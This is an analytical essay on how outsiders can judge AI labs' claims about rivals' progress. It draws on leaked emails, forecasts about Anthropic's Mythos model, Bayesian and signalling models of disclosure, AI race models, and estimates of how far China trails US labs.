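The number of people who repeat a rumour is also a poor guide to whether it is true. While Farrow was investigating Altman, nearly a dozen officials, investors and people at rival companies called him about a damaging personal allegation that Altman's rivals had been spreading. Many in the industry treated it as common knowledge, but Farrow looked into it for months and found no evidence.

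People with good access can also misjudge a rival's plans. As late as May 2026, many advisers working on OpenAI's and Anthropic's share sales expected OpenAI to be the first to take formal steps towards a listing. But Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. Executives at both companies had been pressing their bankers for information about the other, and some banks put up barriers between their teams to stop leaks.

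Labs sometimes change course in response to public evidence rather than rumour. Three people told Reuters that Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models in late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. OpenAI had released o1 by then, so anyone could have examined the evidence he was acting on.

### What OpenAI's founders and Microsoft believed about Google

Emails released in lawsuits are better evidence of what people believed at the time than interviews given years later. Several of these emails concern Google.

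OpenAI's founders started it partly because of a belief about Google. In a May 2015 email, Altman told Musk it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, told Musk they shared his worry that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

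The belief helped the founders recruit. Farrow and Marantz told WNYC that OpenAI had pitched itself as the good guys and Google as the profit-seeking villain, and that Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI.

The founders were right that Google was ahead in capability. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT and Claude are built. The fear that Hassabis would become a dictator is much harder to assess, because it concerned what he would do with a technology he didn't have. He hasn't become one, but he hasn't had the opportunity. The founders' reason for trusting themselves more than Google looks weaker now, because OpenAI became a for-profit company and the original nonprofit holds a minority stake of roughly a quarter.

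In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk wrote to its leaders that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the chance of OpenAI being relevant next to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He added that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately.

OpenAI changed in 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, so nobody can know how it would have done without the money. But $1 billion was far less than Musk had called for, and a year later OpenAI released GPT-3, one of the strongest language models of its day. Musk was right that OpenAI needed much more money than it had in 2018, but it didn't need nearly as much, or as soon, as he claimed.

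Microsoft's investment in OpenAI rested partly on a private assessment of Google. The assessment became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. On 12 June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and to Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried". Google had published the design of a language model called BERT, and Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version because its infrastructure was inadequate. Scott judged that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal, which the companies announced the next month.

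Scott was arguing for spending money, as Altman had been when he spoke to the intelligence officials, but Scott had far better evidence. His engineers had struggled to rebuild a published Google model, and another company with enough chips could have run the same comparison. He was right about the gap, but knowing about it wasn't enough to predict who would benefit. The first hugely popular chatbot came from OpenAI, which ran it on Microsoft's servers.

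### The forecasts about Mythos

When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave defenders time to fix weaknesses in their software, but only until another lab released an equally good hacking model with fewer limits. The value of the restriction therefore depended on how long other labs would take to build one.

Anthropic reportedly estimated that other labs would catch up in six to eighteen months. Separately, gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), published on 18 April, quotes Amodei as expecting China to have "a replicate of Mythos capabilities within 12 months". The article is a poor source because it is AI-generated and describes Mythos as the successor to the Claude 3.5 models, which were nearly two years old by then. But the forecast fits Amodei's November estimate of the American lead.

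| Forecast made in April 2026 | Window | State of the evidence in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks: a similar model is weeks or months away | No end date | Borne out by GPT-5.5, if cybersecurity tests are a fair measure |
| Anthropic, as reported: other labs will catch up in six to eighteen months | October 2026 to October 2027 | Too slow for OpenAI; still open for other labs |
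| Amodei, as reported: China will match Mythos within 12 months | Until April 2027 | Still open |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, within weeks of Anthropic's forecast. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on cybersecurity tests. If those tests measure what made Mythos dangerous, the first rival arrived more than five months before the earliest date Anthropic had forecast. Anthropic could fairly reply that it meant labs in general, not the fastest one, but its estimate, as reported, doesn't make this clear.

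Someone who knew nothing about OpenAI's plans could have made a more accurate forecast than Anthropic did. A rough calculation from Epoch AI's index gives a leading model about a 72% chance of losing its place to a rival within six months. Anthropic's forecast of at least six months almost ruled this out. The index measures general ability, not hacking, and Anthropic may have had good reason to think Mythos was further ahead than most leading models are, but its forecast needed strong evidence.

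Anthropic apparently underestimated a rival, which made restricting Mythos look more useful than it was. Critics tend to suspect labs of the opposite error, exaggerating their rivals' progress so that they can release sooner. But a low estimate also serves a lab's interests, since a model that nobody else can match for six months is easier to sell.

The forecast about China is harder to judge. Kimi K3, released in July, fell well short of the best American models in AISI's simulated network attack. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, which would put it level with the best models of March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. But hacking ability jumped that spring, so a Chinese model could match the best models of March and still be well behind Mythos.

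The wording of Amodei's prediction will make it hard to settle even in April 2027. AISI could run its network attack test on Mythos Preview and the best downloadable Chinese model, and if the Chinese model did as well, Amodei would have been right. If it did worse, he could still say that a Chinese lab had an equal model in-house, because he predicted what China would "have", which includes unreleased models.

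Anthropic has spent the year blocking Chinese accounts and pressing for tighter chip controls. If no Chinese lab matches Mythos by April, Amodei may have been wrong, or those measures may have worked.

### Why these cases give no error rate

How a case turned out had a lot to do with whether it came to light, so counting these verdicts would not show how often labs are wrong about their rivals.

Altman's claim about China appeared in an investigation of whether he can be trusted, and reporters on that subject are less likely to include a claim that proved accurate. Litigants publish claims that help their case, as OpenAI did in March 2024 when it released Musk's "0%" email to answer his lawsuit. The Mythos forecasts can be checked because the forecasters named a number of months, and people who do that may be more careful than others. OpenAI is involved in most of the older cases, partly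 because so many reporters and lawyers have pursued it, so these cases can't show whether its leaders are less reliable than Google's.

Suppose labs make 100 private claims about rivals and 20 are false, an error rate of 20%. If half of the false claims eventually become public but only a tenth of the true ones do, outsiders will see ten false claims and eight true ones, and will think labs are wrong more than half the time. If labs instead advertise the claims they got right, so that half of the true claims become public but only a tenth of the false ones do, outsiders will see 40 true claims and two false ones, and will put the error rate below 5%.

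The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of claim. OpenAI was right that Anthropic had a chatbot, and Scott was right that Google was ahead, while no evidence emerged for the claims about what China or Hassabis wanted. But a rival confirms a capability when it releases a model, and hardly anything can confirm an intention it never acted on. Even if Musk had been right about Hassabis, the emails and later events might look much the same.

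## Weighing a claim whose evidence stays secret

Nobody has reliable figures on how often labs' claims about their rivals are true. Readers can still estimate how much a new claim should change their beliefs, provided they can judge how likely the lab would have been to make it if it were false.

### How far one statement should move a reader

Bayes' rule describes how to update a belief when new evidence arrives, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 30% chance gives odds of 0.3 divided by 0.7, or 0.43. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

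> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

To turn the new odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that Lab B will match Lab A's unreleased model within six months. This assumed figure lies between the estimates that public data gave for a Chinese and an American rival. Lab A then says that Lab B will do it, but shows no evidence. If there is a 90% chance that Lab A would say this if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.64, and the outsider's belief rises to about 39%. If the chance that Lab A would say it when it was false were only 10%, the ratio would be 9, the odds would rise to 3.86, and the belief to about 79%.

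The 40-point difference between the two calculations comes entirely from how readily Lab A would make a false claim, since it is equally likely to make a true one in both.

A figure of 0.6 would suit a lab that wants to release anyway, relies on one former employee's account, and will face no consequences if it turns out to be wrong. The lab could be wrong without lying, because rivals' plans slip and people who fear losing a race probably pay more attention to alarming rumours than to reassuring ones. To justify 0.1, Lab A would need a first-hand source, a precise claim, and a history of keeping quiet when its rivals weren't close.

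Even then, 0.1 is hard to justify for a forecast, because an honest lab with good sources will often be wrong about the future. When pressed, Lab A gave its own forecast a 70% chance of being right. An outsider who ends up at 79% trusts Lab A's secret evidence more than Lab A does, which seldom makes sense, since Lab A has presumably seen the public evidence too. Moving from 30% to 70% takes a ratio of about 5.4. A ratio of 9 better suits a claim about the present, such as "Lab B has this model in-house", from someone who saw the model tested.

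The starting point also matters. If Lab B is Chinese and the outsider starts from 17%, a ratio of 1.5 leaves them below 25%, and even a ratio of 9 leaves them below two-thirds.

### What cheap talk can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what a listener can learn from someone who wants to influence them. An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. The sender can say anything without penalty. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. The message can convey more when the two sides want similar things.

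Suppose a regulator has to decide how many months of safety testing Lab A must do, and wants the testing to last exactly until Lab B catches up. The regulator thinks Lab B is equally likely to catch up at any time in the next 12 months. Lab A knows the true date but wants to stop testing two months before it. If the regulator believed any exact date Lab A gave, Lab A would always give one two months too early.

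But two vague messages can still work. Lab A says "soon" if Lab B is less than 10 months away and "not soon" otherwise. The regulator requires five months of testing after "soon" and 11 after "not soon", which are the midpoints of the two ranges. If Lab B is eight months away, Lab A wants six months of testing, so it prefers five months over 11 and says "soon". If Lab B is 11 months away, Lab A wants nine months, so it prefers 11 months over five and admits that Lab B isn't close by saying "not soon".

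"Soon" is weak evidence here that Lab B is within six months. Lab A always says "soon" when Lab B is that close, but also says it two-thirds of the time when Lab B is further away, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. If Lab A wanted to stop only one month early, "soon" would mean that Lab B was less than eight months away. If Lab A wanted to stop three or more months early, it would say "soon" however far away Lab B was, and the regulator would learn nothing.

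Lab A's vagueness doesn't depend on its need to protect its source. A lab with nothing to hide would be just as vague if it and its listener wanted different decisions. The example also shows that a lab's reassurances about a rival can be more informative than its warnings. "Not soon" rules out every date in the next 10 months, whereas "soon" rules out only the two months after that.

### When silence counts against a lab

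Sometimes a speaker could prove a claim but chooses not to. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models in which the speaker can withhold information but can't lie, because others can verify what the speaker says.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the simplest example. A seller has a box that could hold up to 100 apples. He can state a minimum or say nothing, but he can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to reveal how many he has.

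In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data, whose customers assume the worst about anything he withholds. Milgrom also considered a customer who can take in only a few pieces. The salesman then shows his best ones, and the customer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. A senator reading a two-page letter from a lab is in a similar position, but can't safely make that assumption, because the lab's strongest evidence may also be its most sensitive. Anthropic has said this about the evidence on its own progress.

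Grossman's argument applies only to statements that others can easily verify. He contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify mainly because "best" is undefined. Lab A's claim has the same problem because "match" is undefined.

When buyers can't verify quality, Grossman's alternative is for the seller to offer a warranty on something they can observe. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car was built, but they can tell when it breaks down, so they become suspicious of a seller who won't offer a full warranty. Lab A can't reveal what its engineer told it, but everyone will see whether Lab B releases a matching model by September. Lab A could promise four extra months of testing on its next model if Lab B hasn't released one by then. If Lab A puts the chance of that release at 70%, the penalty would have to be one it could tolerate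 three times in ten. If Lab A refused to accept any penalty at all, it couldn't cite secrecy as the reason.

Buyers assume a silent seller has no apples because they know he has counted them. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold even information whose release wouldn't affect their company's earnings. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Kwon (1988) analysed one explanation. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news by staying silent.

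An outsider can treat Lab A's silence the same way. Suppose Lab A would publish any proof it could safely share, and has no proof if its claim is false. If a true claim would come with shareable proof 90% of the time, the absence of proof has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and cuts the outsider's belief from 39% to about 6%. If a true claim would come with shareable proof only 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.8 and belief falls only to about 34%. An outsider who thinks Lab A's evidence is mostly the word of a nervous engineer should therefore lower their belief only slightly because of the silence.

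Kwon also points out how outsiders can discover that a company was withholding information. If managers respond to bad news by producing information that shows things aren't so bad, they probably had it all along. A lab that publishes its logs only after a damaging news story has shown that it could have published them earlier.

Disclosure can also be costly. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, lecture slides on a model by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia, Zhu explains that managers disclose only information that is good enough to be worth the cost. If labelling a box costs Grossman's seller the value of 10 apples, sellers label boxes with more than 20 apples and leave the rest unlabelled. A seller with exactly 20 would get 10 apples' worth either way, since the label costs 10 and buyers would offer 10 for an unlabelled box, the average number those boxes hold. If a label costs 40 apples,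 sellers label only boxes with more than 80, and unlabelled boxes hold 40 on average. Silence from a lab that would lose a lot by speaking therefore suggests only that its evidence isn't overwhelming.

Zhu notes that the downsides of disclosure may shrink over time, so that labs disclose more. In March, Lab A may have good reason to keep quiet about Lab B's training method. If Lab B publishes the method in September, much of that reason disappears, and Lab A's continued silence should count more heavily against its claim about Lab B's progress.

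These results imply that the same silence means different things for different claims:

| Claim | Do outsiders know that the evidence exists? | Cost of showing it | How much silence counts against the claim (rough judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's downloadable model matches ours | Yes; anyone can test the model | Almost none | A great deal |
| A rival copied our model's answers | Yes; the lab keeps logs | Moderate; it could expose customers and detection methods | Somewhat |
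| A former employee says a rival has a strong unreleased model | No | High; the source could lose their career | A little |
| China has a secret AGI project, as Altman told intelligence officials | Altman implied it by promising proof | Low; officials can protect a source | A great deal |

In practice, people are often too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, ran experiments in which one player could share information with another or withhold it. Senders shared good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough when information was withheld. This happened when players got no repeated feedback, and people who hear labs' claims about rivals seldom get any.

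### Signs that a claim deserves more belief

A statement that hurts the speaker can be strong evidence even if speakers rarely make one. Suppose a Chinese lab that is behind says so publicly with probability 0.3, and one that isn't behind says so with probability 0.05. The admission then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of the lab being behind, even though most labs that are behind keep quiet.

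Several Chinese developers made such admissions at a summit in Beijing in January 2026. According to Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was a less than 20% chance that any Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the gap "may actually be widening". Zhipu had gone public two days earlier, so Tang had a reason to sound more optimistic.

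But Tang may also have had a reason to sound pessimistic. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cites an analyst who suggested that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Tang also had no inside knowledge of American labs, so his admission rested partly on a guess about models he hadn't seen. Inc. Russia, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that he thought the gap might be growing because the US had much promising work it hadn't made public.

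What the speaker admitted also matters. Lin was talking about overtaking American labs through fundamental breakthroughs. Even if he is right, a Chinese lab could still match today's best American model in six months.

In its April paper on V4, DeepSeek made a more precise admission, estimating that the model trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months", as quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports that the model was behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on general world knowledge. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), the company had opened up to outside investors that same month. That made it a bad time to understate its abilities, although a lab that is behind because it lacks chips can also use that lag to ask for money.

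Even so, DeepSeek's estimate of how far it trailed was too low. ChinaTalk said the gap "feels further", and CAISI measured a lag of about eight months for V4-Pro. A lab's admission that it is behind is better evidence for the minimum size of the gap than for the maximum.

By September DeepSeek was making a bolder claim. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% on a coding test, against 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A lead of 0.2 points on one test is tiny, and the claim served DeepSeek's interests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that early outside evidence pointed to good value for money but not to a clear lead in intelligence. Outsiders can, however, download the model and check the claim themselves.

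A lab's actions can be better evidence for a claim than its words, but only when those actions would be a mistake if the claim were false. A fast release doesn't pass this test, because Lab A would profit from it whether or not Lab B was close. Anthropic's blocking of Chinese accounts is better evidence, since it would have given up paying customers for nothing if it didn't believe its own logs. Even an action that passes the test shows only that the lab believes the claim. OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because it feared that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot, but Anthropic probably wasn't.

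A reader can also compare what a lab tells different audiences. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, analyses a speaker with two channels, one where misreporting carries no direct penalty and one where it does. A lab's interviews are close to the first, and its filings with regulators or investors are closer to the second, because a false filing can lead to penalties. If Lab A tells reporters that Lab B is six months behind but tells investors that its own lead is secure for two years, the investors probably have the better information. A general warning in a prospectus that rivals might catch up is much weaker evidence, since companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of.

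Several labs saying the same thing can be strong evidence if they learned it separately. Suppose three labs each say that Lab B is close, and each statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If their sources are independent, the ratios multiply to about 3.4, which raises an outsider's belief from 30% to 59%. If all three are repeating a rumour from the same party, the combined ratio may be only 1.5, which raises the outsider's belief to 39%. Labs could help outsiders tell the difference by saying when they first heard the claim and what kind of source it came from, without naming anyone.

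A lab's past accuracy is useful evidence, but its hit rate, the share of its warnings that were right, can mislead. In a hypothetical record of 20 periods, a rival was close to Lab A in 10. Lab A warned of a close rival in nine of those 10 periods and in six of the other 10. Nine of its 15 warnings were right, a hit rate of 60%, but warning in every period would have given a hit rate of 50%. Lab A was only 1.5 times as likely to warn when a rival was close as when none was, a figure called the likelihood ratio. To calculate it, outsiders need to know about the periods in which Lab A gave no warning, and lists of a lab's famous predictions leave those out.

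### Deference and dismissal

Some people think outsiders should simply trust the labs. The best argument for this is that labs know things nobody else does, from their own logs and from people they have hired away from rivals. An outsider who waits for public proof may get it too late to act.

But trusting insiders doesn't settle much when they disagree. Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before becoming Tencent's chief AI scientist, knew both sides better than most. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that at the Beijing summit he called three to five years a realistic time for China to catch up. Lin thought it unlikely that a Chinese company would take the lead in that time. Bloomberg, however, counted Yao among the pessimists, so even accounts of what insiders said can differ.

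Deference also makes labs' statements less informative, because regulators can learn from labs only if labs expect scepticism. If regulators believed every claim about a rival, Lab A would have a reason to make one whenever it wanted to release a model. The probability that it would make the claim when it was false might rise from 0.6 to 0.9, the same as when it was true, which would give the claim a likelihood ratio of 1.

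Others would ignore any claim that comes without evidence. Their best argument is that if a lab gains from being believed and loses nothing by being wrong, it would make the same claim whether or not it was true. Milgrom calls this kind of signal neutral because it doesn't change anyone's beliefs. Ignoring such claims might also push labs to provide proof.

Milgrom's paper includes an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman says, so the salesman has no reason to say anything informative, and neither can do better by changing alone. Milgrom considered it unnatural, because a buyer wouldn't ignore very precise information. Similarly, a reader shouldn't ignore a claim from Lab A that names a rival, a test and a date. A biased speaker can also be informative, as long as its interests aren't too far from the listener's. Someone who dismissed every rumour in November 2022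 would have missed that Anthropic did have a chatbot.

People who dismiss a claim also tend to treat it as false when it is only unsupported. An outsider who ignores Lab A's statement still has their earlier estimate of Lab B's progress, and if Lab B is a leading American lab, that estimate was already above Lab A's threshold for releasing.

Dismissing unverifiable claims makes more sense as a rule for institutions than as a way to form beliefs. A regulator could think there is a 39% chance that Lab A is right that Lab B will catch up, and still refuse to relax a requirement until Lab A shows someone its evidence. This would give labs a reason to produce evidence. It might be a good policy, but it doesn't make Lab B any less likely to catch up.

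## Whether a true claim would justify speed or release

Suppose Lab A is right, and Lab B will match its unreleased model within six months. That alone doesn't justify releasing now and skipping four months of testing. Lab A also needs these premises:

- Going faster keeps Lab A ahead.
- Lab B would not slow down if Lab A did.
- Lab A will use its lead to make AI safer.
- This particular release changes the outcome.

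Even if a lab is right about its rival's progress, it could be wrong about any of the other assumptions needed to justify speeding up or releasing a model. Those assumptions depend much less on secret sources than the original claim does, so outsiders can argue about them on fairly equal terms.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

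Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

How much safety the winner chooses in equilibrium depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | The winner's safety (at most 1) |
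|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ / *en* |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / *e*, where Δ is the leader's advantage over the second team |

In the last formula, suppose *e* = 1 and the leader's advantage is 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team will choose slightly less than 0.2 and win, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader is secure only if it cuts its own safety level to 0.3, since the second team would then need a level below zero to win. The leader therefore wins with a 70% chance of disaster. If *e* were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win.

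These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when μ is 1.5:

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous because teams adjust their precautions to their position. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to pick one level of safety for every position it might be in. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A leader with a big advantage can be completely safe, but most advantages are small. The middle row contains an exception, where less hostile teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own, although knowing nothing is still safest.

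A true claim about a rival can therefore make things worse once people believe it. The model is also no justification for a lab to cut its precautions in response, because the chance of disaster can be 50% even when each team does the best it can for itself.

Armstrong and colleagues don't include false beliefs, but their last formula shows what effect these could have. Suppose again that *e* = 1. If a leader's real advantage is 0.6 but it believes a rumour that it is only 0.2, it cuts its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles from 40% to 80%. If the real advantage is 0.2 but the leader believes it is 0.6, a rival who knows the truth can win with a safety level just under 0.4. The chance of disaster is then about 60%, compared with 80% if the leader had known the truth. The leader loses the race by overestimating its lead, but everyone is safer, which is a good reason not to judge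 which mistake is worse by a lab's own interests.

The model assumes a single race with one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas real labs release one AI system after another and several could do harm. It also leaves out agreements between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one, in which companies promise to donate much of any enormous profit from AI. This makes losing less bad, so it works like lower enmity and the winner takes more precautions. In this version, companies that know each other's capabilities are often *more* willing to sign, so information may be less dangerous among rivals who can make deals.

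### What people do when they fall behind

Other theorists, including Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), have studied how information and uncertainty can encourage risky deployment. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) write that there is limited direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. They ran a game to collect some.

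Players competed in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last.

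Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and players' risk preferences, measured separately, didn't predict their choices.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. In its strongest result, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

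The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker, and it is mixed. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice. The effect also depended on the player's own last move. Adding the published coefficients suggests that for a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

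The players' setbacks hurt only themselves, while an AI disaster could hurt people who never entered the race. The players could also see what their opponent had done, which labs usually can't, so the experiment can't show how people react to a false rumour about a rival. It does give Lab A some reason to think that Lab B will respond to a rushed release by rushing its own.

### When a rival won't slow down

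Even if a rival will carry on regardless, a leader may do better by pausing. Many arguments for racing leave this possibility out. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two countries that can each race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and ask how bad a catastrophe has to be, relative to the value of winning, before pausing is in a country's own interest.

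Whether a true claim about a rival's progress would justify speed depends on how far ahead the leader is and how much both countries fear catastrophe. When they are nearly level and don't fear catastrophe enough, both race. If they fear it more, both may prefer a joint pause but hesitate to trust each other. With a larger gap, the leader may pause while the country behind keeps racing, because the leader is still likely to win and has more to lose from a disaster. If the catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause without an agreement.

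The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on building superintelligence. Its conclusion also depends heavily on how much governments fear losing control, which is hard to measure. Still, the paper shows why a lab can't justify its decision just by saying that competitors won't stop. The lab should also say how large its lead is and how bad it thinks an accident would be.

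### How far behind China would be on its own

ChinaTalk disputes the usual worry that if American labs slow down, Chinese labs will continue at the same pace and overtake them. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind now, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese labs couldn't follow American work.

The larger figure starts from an estimate by IFP, a think tank. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power, IFP calculates that the American labs' 16-fold advantage in computing power, counting what Chinese labs rent abroad, should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, from scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the lag Epoch AI measures.

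ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit Chinese labs get from following is a little larger. Besides distillation, they can use methods that American labs have already shown to work and, a few months later, buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of the price. ChinaTalk rejects the idea that Chinese labs make up the difference by being more efficient, because American labs can run more experiments and Chinese innovations spread to them too.

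IFP's estimate can also show how much of their lead American labs would lose under a limit on computing power. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, and every doubling is worth the same, each doubling is worth about 3.3 months. Halving American labs' computing power would therefore cut their 13-month advantage to just under 10. If Chinese labs still recovered half of the advantage by following, the visible lead would fall from 6.5 months to about five. If they still recovered a full 6.5 months, it would fall to about three. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, which holds for a cut of this size. A cut of three-quarters would remove the whole visible lead if Chinese labs still recovered 6.5 months.

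Delaying releases works differently, because the labs keep building. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and a Chinese lab needs 6.5 months after release to match it. If the American lab releases the model immediately, the Chinese lab catches up in mid-July. If it waits six months, the Chinese lab catches up the following January, still slightly earlier than it would have on its own. The real gap nearly doubles, but outsiders who compare release dates see no change. Longer delays would add little, because by then the Chinese lab would be relying on its own work. Leaks and theft would also reduce the benefit, since they can expose unreleased models.

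Labs may be able to get some of this benefit without delaying anything. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90% to 99%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and the code a model writes and the actions it takes remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) also thinks that the US has room to slow down, but his figures raise a problem for ChinaTalk's. By his figures, the US has nine times China's computing power overall, but a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. At 3.3 months per doubling, a 3.5-fold advantage amounts to a lead of about six months, which is almost the whole measured lag and leaves little for distillation to explain.

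The two ratios measure different things, so both may be right. If the ratio of 16 determines how fast a lab progresses, China depends heavily on American models and would struggle to take the lead. If the ratio of 3.5 does, Chinese labs are roughly where their own computing power should put them, and a long American slowdown could let them overtake American labs. The 13-to-14-month figure is one plausible estimate.

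### The case that every month counts

President Trump took the opposing view that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. People who believe this see coming second as a permanent loss, so they consider every delay serious. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in the UnHerd article *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

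The best reason to take this argument seriously is that AI has begun to help build its successors. If a better model makes its developer faster, a lead of weeks could grow, and rivals could not count on closing it. Anthropic accepts much of this. Its May paper on 2028 described America's task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called his company's six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

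But the same reasoning implies that speed is more dangerous. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the US would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. He also asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination.

A lost lead might not be permanent either. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power would make a lab's research about 1.9 times as fast as an equally capable rival's. If a Chinese lab caught up, an American lab with that advantage could rebuild a six-month lead, measured at the Chinese lab's pace, in about seven months. He adds that rushing can itself cause delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. His case would be weaker if China pooled its labs' computing power or if chip controls failed, and he considers both possibilities.

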